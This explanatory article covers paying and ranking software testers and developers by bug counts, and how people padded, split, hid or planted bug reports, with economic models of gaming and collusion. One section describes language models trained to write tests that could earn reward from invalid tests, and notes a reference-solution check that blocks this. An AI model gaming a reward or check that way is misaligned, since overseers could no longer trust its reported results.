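# Paying and ranking software testers and developers by bug counts, and how the counts were gamed

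## How bug reports are counted and tied to pay

A software bug, or defect, is a fault in a program. Developers write and repair the code, and many software companies also employ testers to find bugs before customers do. A tester who finds one describes how the program misbehaves in a bug report, which is stored in a database the whole team shares. A large product accumulates thousands of these reports. Because the reports are easy to count and include people's names, some managers have used the counts to set pay, rank staff or assign blame. People have responded to these bug-count incentives by padding and splitting their reports, keeping known bugs out of the database and, in some accounts, working together to plant bugs. AI researchers have since created a similar incentive by training language models to write tests and scoring the models on how often code fails those tests.

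### The life of a bug report

Joel Spolsky's *Painless Bug Tracking* (Joel on Software, 2000) follows one made-up bug report from beginning to end. A tester named Jill finds that uploading a file from her company's new Macintosh program crashes the server. She experiments until she has reduced the roughly 20 steps in her notes to four that cause the crash every time. She then files a report with the three things that Spolsky, whose company sold a bug-tracking program, wants in every report: the steps, what she expected to see, and what she saw instead.

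The report goes to the lead developer, Willie. The next day he resolves it as "won't fix" because the server software comes with Linux and is not the company's code. Jill reactivates the report because no other program has ever crashed that server for her. Willie passes it to Mikey, who wrote the upload feature. Mikey misreads the problem, fixes a different bug and resolves the report as fixed. Jill repeats her four steps on the new version, gets the same crash and sends the report back. Mikey then finds the real cause, which is that his own text-copying function leaves off the marker for the end of the text. He resolves the report as fixed again, and Jill checks the fix and closes the report. The process takes three days, and a manager who counted "fixed" labels would credit Mikey twice for the same bug.

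Resolving a report and closing it are separate steps in this story. Anyone can resolve a report, but by Spolsky's "golden rule" only the person who opened it can close it. *Let the Bug Reporter Have the Last Word* (2025) argues for the same rule a quarter of a century later, partly on the ground that a developer who closes someone else's report offends and discourages the person who filed it. Real trackers apply the rule less strictly. Microsoft's *Define, capture, triage, and manage bugs in Azure Boards*, the guide to one widely sold tracker, says that the person who created the bug "typically" verifies the fix and closes the report. The tracker's default process used to send every resolved bug back to its creator automatically, and a team can still restore that rule. At Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, quality-assurance staff either verify a resolved report or reopen it.

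Testers have power mainly through the reports they file. *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues, 2012) describes how this worked for two releases of Microsoft Windows. The person who opened a report filled in every field except the resolution. They rated severity from 1, for typos and cosmetic blemishes, to 4, for crashes, hangs and security holes, though others could change the rating later. Microsoft's Azure guide, which numbers severity in the opposite direction, calls it "a subjective rating", and people do argue over it. One of the 358 Microsoft employees who answered a survey by Zimmermann and colleagues wrote that when the assigned developer thinks a bug is too mild to fix, "every bug has to be fought for by the person who opened it".

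The developer's power lies in the resolution, the label that ends work on a report. Trackers differ in their wording, but the usual choices are these:

- fixed: someone has changed the program and believes the fault is gone;
- duplicate: another report already covers the same bug;
- by design: the program is meant to behave that way;
- won't fix: the bug is real, but the team will leave it alone, at least for now;
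- not reproducible: nobody on the team could make it happen again.

Several of these labels are judgements, and a tester and a developer can disagree about them in good faith. Many teams settle such cases in triage meetings, where the project owner and others review the open reports and decide which deserve work. In *Issues about Metrics about Bugs*, a magazine column, the testing consultant Bolton (2009) writes that the project owner has the final decision, even on what counts as a bug. Bolton describes a bug as a relationship between a product and some person who values it, which makes bugs awkward to count.

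### Why managers count reports

Aranda and Venolia (2009), in *The Secret Life of Bugs*, give the simplest reason for relying on bug counts, which is that no one can keep the details of thousands of bugs in mind. People instead judge a project's health by its bug count and someone's productivity by the number of bugs closed. Cem Kaner, a professor of software engineering and former test manager, lists other uses in his slide deck *Software-Related Measurement* (2007). A bug count may also stand in for the product's reliability, the likely cost of customer support, a tester's skill, a programmer's incompetence and the time left before the product can ship. The same bug report can therefore raise a tester's score and lower a programmer's.

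Test departments also count bugs to justify their own budgets. Huber (1999), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness Measures To Help Guide the Business of Software Testing*, describes how a five-person team at Hewlett-Packard chose measures for the company's LaserJet test lab in Boise. The team rated "defects found per week" as highly important and easy to put in place. Its stated goal was to show customers the value of the lab's work. Huber warns against using the number by itself to judge how efficient the testing was, because the quality of the software under test might affect it more than the rigour of the testers. Huber says a better measure would be customer centre data on the defects the lab had missed. These measures covered the lab as a whole, and Huber did not propose using them to rank the people in it.

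Bug counts are only as accurate as the records they come from, and Aranda and Venolia found poor records at Microsoft. They picked ten recently closed bugs there and interviewed 26 people to reconstruct the history of each. The database record was wrong or misleading in seven of the ten cases. One bug, for example, was marked "won't fix" when it should have been marked "by design". They then surveyed Microsoft staff about the last bug each had helped to resolve, and 110 replied, a response rate of about 7 per cent. Ten per cent said that the resolution field was inaccurate. The recorded owner was driving the work in only 34 per cent of cases and had nothing to do with the bug in 11 per cent. The study covered only one company, few people answered the survey, and the research was about how people coordinate and did not ask about pay. Still, a manager who totals bugs per owner from records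 like these will often credit or blame the wrong person, even if nobody has tried to manipulate the counts.

### The textbook rates, and what they stand in for

Kaner (1999), in *Don't Use Bug Counts to Measure Testers*, quotes two of the formulas that software measurement textbooks gave managers. Grady and Caswell's *Software Metrics* suggested "average reported defects per working day". Fenton and Pfleeger's book of the same name defined "tester efficiency" as the number of faults found per thousand lines of code (KLOC).

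Suppose a tester files 60 reports in 20 working days, each about a different fault, on a program of 30,000 lines. That is 3 reports a day and 2 faults per thousand lines. The tester can raise the first rate by filing faster, whatever the reports contain, but cannot find more faults per thousand lines than the developers left there.

Neither book meant these rates as grades for individuals. *Measurement Issues and Software Testing*, a draft textbook chapter (Kaner, 2001), notes that the formulas describe averages, and that Grady and Caswell were among several advocates of measurement who warned against measuring individuals. Tom DeMarco, another writer on measurement, made an exception for numbers that are used to coach the person measured or to help them spot their own trends, and are otherwise kept private. Kaner nonetheless kept meeting managers who calculated the rates for each person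 and used them in decisions about raises, promotions and layoffs, or test managers who worked for such managers. In his view, group totals avoid this problem less than they seem to, because a figure for a group's productivity is a personal grade for whoever runs the group.

Kaner calls a number used in this way a surrogate measure, meaning something easy to count that stands in for a quality that is hard to measure. Here, the number of bugs a tester reports stands in for how good she is. Kaner's chapter contrasts this with measuring a table with a ruler. If a six-foot table is cut down to four feet, the reading falls to four, because the ruler and the table share a scale and a known relationship connects them. No such relationship connects testers to bug counts. If a tester becomes 20 per cent better at her job, nobody can say how much her count should rise, or whether it should rise at all,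 since she may now spend her time on a few subtle faults. Nor does a 20 per cent rise in her count show that she has improved, since the code might be buggier or she might have started to report cosmetic flaws such as crooked icons. Kaner concluded that managers should not rank testers by bug counts at all.

Kaner allows that even a weak surrogate measure is useful and safe between friends who only want to spot a trend, but asks for higher standards once rewards or punishments depend on the result.

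### Five ways to attach money or rank

Bug-count incentives differ in who gains or loses and what triggers the gain or loss. The table applies the five main forms to the bug Jill found in Mikey's code.

| Scheme | What counts | Jill and Mikey's bug |
|---|---|---|
| The employer pays or ranks testers by reports filed | Every report, whatever becomes of it | Jill gains one on the first day |
| Testers get credit only for reports resolved as fixed | Reports with the label "fixed" | Jill has nothing while the label is "won't fix", then gains one |
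| The employer ranks developers by bugs against their code | Bugs in code that the developer wrote | Mikey is in the clear while Willie blames the server, then has one against him |
| The employer pays both sides per bug | Bugs found, for the tester; bugs fixed, for the developer | Jill and Mikey both earn money from Mikey's mistake |
| The employer judges either side by escaped bugs | Bugs that reach customers | Neither loses anything, because Jill caught the bug in time |

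Payment per report leaves the count in the tester's hands, because filing is the one step that she controls completely. Credit for fixed reports alone gives the developer a say in her pay. Researchers have a formula that resembles this second scheme. For a statistical study of reopened bugs, with no pay involved, Zimmermann and colleagues gave each person who opened reports a "reputation":

reputation = (earlier reports opened and fixed) / (earlier reports opened + 1)

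The 1 added to the denominator keeps a beginner from getting a perfect score. One fix out of one report gives 1/2, while 100 out of 100 gives 100/101, or about 0.99. In *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed*, a companion study of the same two Windows releases, Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues found that reports from people with better reputations were more likely to lead to a fix. So were reports that stayed within one team or among people who worked near each other. Good reporters may simply write better reports, which would account for part of the first result. The second is harder to attribute to the tester's skill, and it suggests that credit for fixes would partly depend on where testers sit and whom they know.

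Under the third scheme, every report counts against the developer, who therefore has a reason to mark it "by design" or "duplicate" rather than "fixed". When testers and developers are both paid per bug, neither has a financial reason to want fewer bugs, and the employer bears the whole cost.

A high count of escaped bugs, those found after release, can have causes that testers seldom control. The measure looks like the soundest of the five because it counts problems that affect customers, and Bolton had worked with several companies that used it to assess their testing or their testers. He accepts that many bugs after release may mean poor testing, but they may equally mean a very complex product, developers who did not check their own work, a rushed schedule, or a sensible decision by management to ship with known problems.

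### Tests, expected outputs and rewards

A bug report relies on someone's judgement of what the program should have done. A programmer can also write that judgement as code, so that a machine can check it. This code is called a unit test. It runs a piece of the program on one input and compares the result with an expected output. A simple unit test can be written in three lines of Python code.

```python
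def larger(a, b):
    return a if a > b else b
assert larger(3, 7) == 7
```

The first two lines are the code under test, a function that returns the larger of two numbers. The third line is the unit test. Its input is 3 and 7, its expected output is 7, and `assert` stops the program with an error if the function returns anything else. Spolsky asks for the same information in a bug report: what to do, what should happen, and what happened instead.

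The function is correct, so it can also serve as a reference solution, a program known to be right that people use to check tests. A test is valid if it runs and its expected output is right, so that correct code passes it. The test above is valid. If its last number were changed to 3, it would be invalid, because the correct function would fail it. A valid test is not always useful, because it can miss bugs. For example, a faulty version of the function might always return the first number. The test above catches this fault because the faulty version returns 3 where the test expects 7. A test that expects 7 from the inputs 7 and 3 is also valid, but it misses the fault because the first number is the right answer.

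Training by reward uses a number in place of money. A language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, and its behaviour depends on a large set of internal numbers. During training, the model writes several tests for a piece of code, and a scoring program runs each test and returns a number, the reward. Over many rounds, the training procedure adjusts the internal numbers to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. If the reward is one point for every test that the code fails, the invalid test that expects 3 earns a point even when the code is correct, much as a worthless report earns money for a tester paid per report. The scoring program can prevent this by first running each test on a reference solution and giving no points if that solution fails.

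## What economic theory predicts when bugs are counted

Kaner objected to bug counts because nobody knows how a tester's count relates to her ability. Economists ask how she will behave once her pay depends on that count. They have mostly studied factory hands, teachers and salespeople, but their reasoning applies to testers with little change. It predicts that a bonus for finding bugs will draw effort away from work that nobody counts, and that it can give a tester and the developer whose code she checks a shared interest that conflicts with their employer's.

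### Austin's model of divided effort

When Kaner and Spolsky write about measurement, they draw on Robert Austin's *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996), which began as his doctoral thesis. Austin models a job with three people: a customer who wants the work, an employer who arranges it (the "principal") and a worker who does it (the "agent"). The worker has limited effort to divide between at least two tasks. A tester, for example, can hunt for new bugs or investigate the ones she already has, so that a developer can find the cause quickly.

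The customer cares about how workers divide their effort among tasks, as well as how much effort they make. Some tasks are critical, meaning that neglecting them makes the rest worthless. Austin takes an example from Peter Blau's study of an employment agency, where interviewing job seekers achieved nothing if nobody contacted employers.

Austin then compares three ways of supervising the worker. If the employer measures nothing, the worker relies on her own wish to do a good job. She picks roughly the right mix of tasks if she knows what the customer wants, though she may work less hard than the employer would like. Under what Austin calls full supervision, the employer measures and pays for every critical task. The worker then works harder and the mix stays right, but this is expensive. Employers usually choose partial supervision, paying only for the tasks that are easy to measure. The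 worker shifts her effort towards those tasks, and the customer can end up worse off than with no measurement at all.

Austin calls this outcome dysfunction. In their foreword to the book, the software consultants Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister describe it as a number that goes up "comfortingly" while results on the underlying goal get worse. In the second chapter, *A Closer Look at Measurement Dysfunction*, Austin stresses that dysfunction violates the spirit of an organisation's stated intentions, but not necessarily the letter. Spolsky retells a clear case in *Measurement* (Joel on Software, 2002). The computer maker Gateway withheld monthly bonuses from support staff who spent more than 13 minutes talking to a customer. Staff began to end calls by hanging up, pretending that the line was faulty or sending out new parts, and Gateway's customer satisfaction fell from among the best in the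 industry to below average.

Employers may be slow to notice, because the number they watch improves. Austin's "earnest" explanation is that they mistake partial supervision for full supervision. He also offers a "cynical" explanation for cases where he thinks the designers of a measurement system know it is unlikely to work but carry on anyway.

The model is weakest in assuming that workers have good will and good information. Code Arcana's blog post *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* questions the assumption that workers know what customers want, since most organisations leave that knowledge to product managers. A conscientious tester who never hears from a customer may choose the wrong mix of work even without a bonus. The reviewer also complains that Austin argues against pay for measured output but gives no convincing way to get more work out of people.

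### One number, two uses

Austin separates measurement for motivation, which is meant to change what people do, from measurement for information, which should not. Information can help a manager improve a process, as when a weekly count of open bugs leads a team to redesign its worst module, or coordinate work, as when the count leads the manager to postpone a release. The same count becomes motivational when the manager uses it to decide who gets a raise.

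Austin doubts that managers can keep counts meant for planning from being used to set pay, because the same number can serve either purpose. Even if a manager promises that the counts are only for planning, staff will assume that they might one day affect pay and will prepare for that, unless trust is unusually high. Several of the eight software measurement experts whom Austin interviewed compared a manager to a pilot reading cockpit instruments. Austin objects that this comparison leaves out the staff, whom he likens to gremlins in the cockpit who work the wing flaps and the fuel, control what the instruments show, and fear that the pilot will replace them.

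This argument implies that bug counts can become unreliable even in a company that has never based pay on them, and that a promise not to use the counts against people helps only as far as they believe it.

### A tester with 40 hours

A made-up example shows how strongly a flat fee can affect which bugs a tester looks for. A tester has 40 hours and earns $10 for each bug she reports. Finding a hard bug, such as one that occasionally corrupts a customer's data, takes her eight hours and is worth $2,000 to her employer. Finding a trivial one, such as a crooked icon, takes half an hour and is worth $20. The program has plenty of both.

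| How she spends the week | Reports | Her fees | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on hard bugs | 5 | $50 | $10,000 |
| 24 hours on hard bugs, 16 on trivial ones | 35 | $350 | $6,640 |
| All on trivial bugs | 80 | $800 | $1,600 |

The tester earns $20 an hour finding trivial bugs and $1.25 an hour finding hard ones. Raising the flat fee per bug leaves the ratio between these rates at 16 to 1. She will turn to hard bugs only when trivial ones become so scarce that each takes eight hours to find, or when the employer pays at least 16 times as much for a hard one. Setting fees by severity could achieve the second condition, but the person who reports a bug usually also rates its severity, and so could overstate it.

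Whether the fee harms the employer depends on what the employee would have done without it. Kaner and Bond (2004), following Austin, distinguish distortion from dysfunction in *Software Engineering Metrics*. A measure causes distortion if it leads an employee to spend time making the number look better at the expense of the organisation's real goals. It is dysfunctional if she then delivers less value than she would have without measurement.

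If she would have chosen the mixed week in the table on a plain salary, the fee causes dysfunction: it more than doubles her count, from 35 to 80, but cuts the value of her work by about three quarters. Suppose instead that on a plain salary she would have spent ten hours on trivial bugs and idled for the rest of the week, producing 20 reports worth $400. The fee then raises the value of her work to $1,600 at a cost of $800, so the employer comes out ahead even though she still ignores every hard bug. People often disagree about bug-count incentives because they disagree about which of these two testers they employ.

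### When a flat wage is best

Austin built his model to go beyond an earlier one by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), they tried to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers who respond to bonuses. They argued that a bonus makes people work harder and also changes how they divide their attention among their duties.

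Take a worker with one task that the employer can measure and another that the employer cannot. Assume for simplicity that the measure is exact, or that the worker does not mind risk, and that she would do some of the unmeasured work even without a bonus for it. Their formula for the best bonus then reduces to

best bonus = B₁ − s × B₂

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of one more hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task, and s is the number of hours the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each hour she adds to the measured one. If an hour of bug hunting is worth $60, an hour of uncounted work is worth $80 and s is 0.5, the best bonus is $60 − $40, or $20 an hour. If s is 0.9, the result is $60 − $72, or −$12. A negative bonus would achieve nothing because a tester can leave reports unfiled, so the best choice is no bonus, even though bug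 hunting is valuable and the employer can count its results perfectly.

If investigating old bugs makes new ones easier to find, s is negative and the best bonus exceeds the value of the bug hunting alone. If the count depends partly on chance and the worker dislikes risk, the best positive bonus is smaller, because the employer has to compensate her for an uncertain income.

In the most extreme version of the model, the worker finds an hour on either task equally tiring, and the unmeasured task is critical in Austin's sense. Any positive bonus then draws all her effort to the measured task, which destroys the value of the job. Under a fixed wage, she will work a certain number of hours and does not mind how she divides them, so the employer can ask for the right mix. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the fixed wage is best here even if she is indifferent to risk. The proof assumes that people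 will do some work without a bonus, an assumption that earlier models of this kind had usually left out.

Employers can also divide the jobs differently, giving one person the easily measured work with strong incentives and another person the rest for a steady wage. A test manager could pay one group by bug count for routine checks and give no bonuses to the people who look for rare crashes. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the same pattern in journalism, where a newspaper may pay a freelance by the word and a staff reporter a salary. They also cite studies of electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales forces where they found individual sales hard to measure. That evidence fits the theory, but it concerns the form of employment and does not provide a value of s for testers, on which the size of the best bonus depends.

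### Collusion between inspector and inspected

Pay can also go wrong because the tester's job includes reporting on somebody else's work. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analyses a hierarchy of owner, supervisor and worker. In one of his examples, the worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The supervisor counts the faulty parts in a sample and reports the number to the owner, who sees only that the parts have arrived.

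If the supervisor and the worker cannot make private deals, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed income, which removes any reason to lie, and cut the worker's pay when the supervisor reports more faults. This scheme fails once private deals are possible. Each reported fault costs the worker money, so the worker can offer the supervisor part of the saving for reporting fewer faults. In this extreme case, the owner can learn nothing from the supervisor at any price and would do better not to hire one. The supervisor becomes useful again if the owner can also observe some result that depends on quality, such as customer complaints.

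The worker need not offer cash. Tirole lists favours, a quiet life for the foreman, jobs for officials who have been kind to a contractor, and affection and respect. These are harder to prove than a bribe. Nobody can go to court over a broken secret deal, so such deals depend heavily on the parties having known each other for a long time. Tirole suggests that organisations therefore have reason to move people around or to hire outsiders with no stake in the place.

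A supervisor can also help a worker by not looking for problems. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. In a software team, a tester might avoid testing a friend's code instead of finding a bug and keeping quiet about it. Her notes would then contain no unreported bug for anyone to discover.

### When a tester and a developer gain by a deal

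Tirole's supervisor has reason to report too few faults. Bug-count incentives can also reward a pair for producing too many, and simple arithmetic shows which way the temptation runs. Let r be the tester's payment for each accepted report and d the developer's, with d negative if the developer pays a penalty. Let c be the cost to the two of them, mostly in time, of making a bug, reporting it and fixing it. Assume for now that nobody will catch them, that neither has a conscience, that they will never deal with each other again, and that each keeps any promise to share the money. Then:

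- planting a bug gains the pair r + d − c;
- hiding a real bug gains the pair −(r + d), because they give up both payments.

Planting therefore pays when r + d is greater than c, and hiding pays when r + d is less than zero.

The employer pays the tester $10 and the developer $10 for each bug. If a planted bug takes up $2 worth of their time, together they make $18 on it, and neither has to bribe the other.

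If an honest bug report earns the tester $10 and costs the developer $50, it leaves the pair $40 worse off. The developer would pay the tester up to $50 to keep the bug unreported, and the tester would accept anything above $10. At a price of $30, each is $20 better off than if the tester had filed the report.

If the tester gains $10 for each bug that counts and the developer loses $10, the total is zero. The developer will pay at most $10 for the tester's silence and the tester will not accept less, so they have nothing to gain from a deal. Planting a bug would only waste their time. Each still has $10 at stake in whether a report counts, so they argue over how it is classified. The developer argues for "duplicate" or "by design", the tester reactivates the report, and each has reason to spend up to $10 worth of the employer's time on winning.

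The total payment per bug matters more than how it is split between tester and developer. If the employer pays testers $10 and developers nothing, r + d is still 10, and a tester can offer a developer half her fee to plant a bug. If the developer is instead penalized $9 when the tester earns $10, the total is $1. Planting a bug is then not worthwhile because it costs $2, and neither is hiding one, because the pair would give up the $1. They would still have reason to quarrel over labels. Setting both payments to zero removes the incentive to plant bugs, hide them or quarrel over labels, but this is the flat wage again, which gives nobody a financial reason to look for bugs.

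A developer paid for fixes may be able to game the scheme alone. In the same Joel on Software essay, Spolsky observes that the way to get ahead in a company that rewards bug fixes is to write a lot of buggy code and then fix it. If the company penalises bugs instead, programmers hide them or avoid telling testers about new code.

### Dropping the assumptions

If the employer has a chance p of catching the pair and imposes a joint penalty F, planting a bug is profitable only when r + d − c is greater than p × F. With $18 to gain and a 1 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $1,800 to deter them. Planting is hard to prove because a planted bug looks like an ordinary mistake. A hidden bug stays in the program, where a customer may run into it, but the employer must still show that the tester knew about it.

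*Conscience.* Most people would feel some reluctance to cheat their employer. The pair stay honest if that reluctance outweighs the gain, and either partner can stop a deal by refusing. Small payments may therefore do no harm where large ones would. But Austin thinks outside rewards can weaken the wish to do good work for its own sake. If so, a bonus that gives people a reason to cheat also makes them less reluctant to do it.

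*Repeated dealings.* Planting bugs requires less trust than hiding them. Under ten and ten, the developer plants a bug and tells the tester, who files the report, and the developer then fixes it. The tester earns money by filing and the developer by fixing, so neither gains by backing out. Under ten and minus fifty, the tester could take the developer's $30 and then file the report anyway for another $10. Strangers who deal once should expect this. If the tester expects further deals that are each worth $20 more to her than honest reporting, a 50% chance of one more is enough to offset the $10 she would gain by cheating. Colleagues who know each other are therefore more likely than strangers to hide bugs together, while planting bugs requires hardly any acquaintance. Moving testers between teams mainly deters hiding, and the employer loses what each tester has learned about the code.

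Tirole points out that colleagues who cannot pay each other can exchange favours instead. Where favours won't work either, collusion requires each person to gain separately. Planting bugs then requires a payment to both the developer and the tester, and a tester who is paid $10 for a bug will report it however much the developer loses.

### What does a bug count measure?

The arithmetic counts accepted reports but doesn't show whether an accepted report deserves payment. Kaner and Bond illustrate this problem with a deliberately silly rule in which a lecturer grades students by how close they sit to the front. The rule assigns numbers consistently, but no theory connects a student's seat to the quality of her work. They ask for such a theory before anyone calls a number a measurement, and they apply ten questions to bug counts to see whether one exists. The central question is how we know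 that the number measures the quality we care about.

Kaner and Bond first try to define the quality that a tester's bug count is supposed to measure. They list skill, effectiveness, efficiency, productivity, diligence, courage and credibility, and a tester can have some of these without the others. A tester who works quickly through code with no bugs in it is efficient but files nothing. Some testers contribute mainly by helping others to find bugs. A count might still rank people roughly, but the size of the gap between two counts means little. If one tester finds 1,000 bugs and another 950, while a third finds 51 and a fourth finds one, the gap is 50 each time, but nobody would conclude that the two differences in ability are equal. The count also depends on the manager, who can make a favourite look brilliant by assigning her the buggiest part of the program.

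Economic theory predicts more distortion the more loosely a measure is tied to the quality it is meant to capture. When bugs are counted, it predicts shallower tests, less coaching of colleagues and less research into each bug. Thorough testing, coaching and research correspond to the unmeasured tasks in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

One defense of counting bugs is that managers have to judge people somehow, and an imperfect count may be better than a boss's impression. DeMarco went further in 1995, when he wrote that the defect count was the one metric worth collecting "now and forever". Kaner and Bond report that Erik Simmons of Intel had success fitting a standard statistical curve to the dates on which testers reported bugs and using it to predict when testing would end. Kaner and Bond call the curve's assumptions plainly false, because it assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find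 and are repaired instantly and perfectly. Simmons agreed that testing often violates these assumptions but found that the forecasts were usually accurate anyway. A false model can forecast well while people behave as they did before, but Austin's gremlins give a reason to doubt that people will keep doing so once their bosses watch the curve.

Both examples support counting bugs but not paying for them, and Kaner's call for higher standards when rewards are at stake still applies. DeMarco later lost some of his confidence. In the 1996 foreword, he and Lister recall reading Austin's thesis and thinking that it surely could not apply to their own measurements, then concluding, with a "Gulp", that it did.

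An imperfect bonus can still be better than no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a positive bonus whenever the counted work is valuable and displaces little other work, as with the idle tester and her 20 reports. A bonus should also be compared with other ways of judging testers. Kaner and Bond suggest that a manager take a sample of each tester's reports, try to reproduce the bugs, and check whether the steps are clear and the summary accurate. This takes far longer than reading a total from a database, and in 2004 they knew of nobody who had put the whole approach into practice.

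## Case reports of padded and split reports, and of disputes over them

Testers, developers and consultants have complained about bug-count incentives for decades, mostly on blogs and in trade magazines. Much of what they describe matches the economists' predictions. But they often mix what they saw with invented examples and forecasts, and they seldom compare a team before and after its managers began counting bugs.

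### Two low counts that misled

Kaner's 1999 column against bug counts, in Software Testing & Quality Engineering, starts with two projects from his own career. On the first, management was too eager to ship an unreliable product. Kaner assigned one talented tester to hunt for showstoppers, bugs serious enough to block the release. In some months this man filed only four reports, while his eleven colleagues filed perhaps 25 to 150 each. The team kept finding at least one showstopper a week, which delayed the release by six months. In most weeks this tester found one of the showstoppers, and often it was the only one.

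A ranking by bug count would have put him last of twelve. But he reported a showstopper in most weeks, and in his slowest months he filed only four reports, so nearly all of those must have been for bugs serious enough to stop the release.

The second project was a new version of a popular product. The team feared that one risky area, the graphic filters, would bring a flood of support calls. The two testers assigned there found surprisingly few bugs, which could mean either that the code was sound or that they had missed something. Kaner asked a senior tester who knew the subject to check. He spent five weeks on it, found about five bugs, and reported that the first two testers had done good work. Partly because of his report, the company shipped a day early. The product sold a huge number of copies and got few complaints. The low count was good news in this case, but the team needed five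 weeks of an expert's time to find that out.

These are one man's recollections of unnamed products. Kaner mentions no bonus for bugs in either story, so they show that a count can misjudge testers without showing that testers pad it. Padding appears only in his list of things that "can and probably will go wrong" when managers measure individuals this way:

- testers file more reports, but the extra ones are minor, resemble existing reports or quibble about the design;
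- programmers suspect a tester of inflating her count and take her reports less seriously;
- staff see assignments as unfair, because some areas and some kinds of testing yield more bugs than others;
- testers prefer tests that are quick to create and neglect bugs that are important but hard to find;
- testers who coach a colleague or help him build a tool fall behind;
- time spent on documentation, or anything else that does not produce bugs quickly, counts against the tester.

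Kaner cites a 1974 paper by Weinberg and Schulman about programmers to support the general point that people adapt to whatever their bosses measure. The rest is his professional judgement. In his 2007 slides, he also predicted some tricks for the early weeks of a project, such as testing features already known to be broken and running strings of related tests to collect related bugs. He called these "predictable mischief".

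### Splitting one fault into several reports

Larry Osterman, a Microsoft developer, wrote *Larry's rules of software engineering #2* about test leads who judge testers by the number of bugs they report. He imagines two test managers designing such a scheme. They realise that testers could file dozens of bogus reports, so they decide to count only those that developers resolve as "fixed", not those marked "won't fix", "by design" or "not reproducible".

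Osterman then describes a dialog box that asks for a password. The prompt reads "Plsae enter you password", and the box to type in is out of line with the text. Most testers, he writes, would file one report covering the spelling and the alignment. They might add another about translation, because the layout leaves too little space after the prompt. A tester whose performance review depends on the count would report the spelling and the alignment separately. (The prompt has two spelling mistakes, so a determined tester could get three reports out of it.)

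The managers' rule cannot prevent this kind of splitting, since each report describes a real fault that a developer will fix. Osterman considers this example trivial because resolving two such reports takes him little more work than resolving one.

Some faults can be split into far more reports. At a conference in 2009, Bolton tested OpenEMR, an open-source program for medical records, and saw over a dozen cases where it handled user input carelessly. Practically all of its hundreds of input fields seemed to have some such problem. In *Best Bug… or Bugs?* he asks whether that makes one bug report or hundreds. He stopped recording specific cases and filed one report about the general pattern, but admits he would have found the "easy pickings" hard to resist if anyone had been judging him by his bug count.

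Bolton had also dealt with the problem as program manager for a product that an outside company was coding. Each further report of the same kind was worth less to him than the one before. Once his team recognised a pattern, it stopped looking for more examples and told the outside programmers to check the whole product for that fault. A tester paid per report would have had a reason to keep looking. Bolton's decision to file a single report was still a judgement, and another honest tester might have reported the worst fields separately. A manager therefore cannot identify splitting just by looking for several reports with one cause.

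Alex Dorans, who writes about testing video games, describes splitting as a normal response to quotas. In *QA - Defect Count is Defunct* (2018), he says that testers under pressure to meet a weekly bug quota break catch-all reports into a separate report for each symptom. He names no studio and gives no figures. Sharovatov (2026), in *Ninety years of warnings, six KPIs of ignoring them*, predicts that a quota will turn one bug into five tickets, and compares this to what a dolphin named Kelly did. Her trainers in Mississippi gave their dolphins a fish for each piece of litter, whatever its size. Kelly hid paper under a rock at the bottom of the pool and tore off one small piece at a time to trade for fish.

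### An argument over who owns a file

When only fixed bugs count, testers also have a reason to contest any other resolution. Osterman writes that testers become "very combative" when a developer resolves a report as anything other than fixed, and he goes through one such dispute, about file ownership on Windows NT.

The tester reports that when someone logged on as an administrator creates a file, the system records the whole group of administrators as its owner instead of that person. Osterman resolves the report as "by design". The discussion would normally end with his explanation that Windows NT treats all administrators as interchangeable, and that group ownership lets any of them change who may use the file.

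With a performance review at stake, the tester demands to see where the specification for Osterman's feature describes this behaviour. Osterman replies that it doesn't, because the behaviour belongs to the underlying system. The tester threatens to file a bug against the specification for leaving it out. Osterman objects that his specification should not have to explain the Windows security system, and suggests taking it up with the people who write the NT documentation. The tester refuses, and will accept "by design" only if Osterman can produce an NT specification that describes the behaviour. Osterman gives up and tells the tester to file the bug against his specification.

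Osterman now has to document the security system's subtleties himself or find the NT manager responsible and file bugs against that person. Neither brings the product closer to release. The tester has replaced a report that would have earned nothing with one that may be marked "fixed". Osterman concedes that the NT documentation might improve, but says "that's not one of MY review goals". His own review evidently affects what he considers worth doing.

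Osterman offers the managers' conversation as his best guess at their reasoning, and the dialog box and the file dispute as illustrations. He does not say that any of these events happened. He directly reports a more general pattern, in which test leads tend to judge testers this way and testers respond by looking for trivial bugs and fighting over labels. Even in his own example, the tester may have a point, since the behaviour was surprising and the specification did not mention it. A developer in Osterman's position could not tell whether the tester was arguing on the customer's behalf or to get a better review.

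That uncertainty helps to explain why developers start to discount reports. Suppose that a tester on a plain salary files 20 reports a week, of which 16 are worth fixing. Under a bonus she files 50, of which 20 are worth fixing. She has found four more real bugs, but the share of her reports worth fixing has fallen from 80 to 40 per cent. If the developer takes a quarter of an hour to assess each report, he spends an extra seven and a half hours a week to find those four bugs. He may start to skim and mislabel some of the 20 real bugs. Testers who do not pad their counts also suffer if he cannot tell them from those who do. Guo and colleagues' finding about reporters' reputations is consistent with this, though it does not prove it.

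Teams can also argue about labels without any bonus. The programmer Avery Pennarun, who blogs as apenwarr, had followed popular management advice to make testers the developers' adversaries. In *Feynman on actual Quality "Assurance"* (2007), he writes that the developers tested their own work less and that the two sides argued more about what was a bug. Osterman may therefore be blaming the bug count for some quarrels caused by rivalry between testers and developers.

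### Quotas and coveted assignments

Several people who worked in testing say that bug counts put pressure on staff. John Guin, a tester at Microsoft, writes in *defining a bug part 3* that at review time he heard a colleague worry about not having "opened enough bugs last year". Guin thinks the count gets more weight than it deserves because anyone can get it from the database with a simple query. It also leaves out the bugs that his colleagues catch earliest, during design or code review, because they usually sort those out in person without recording them.

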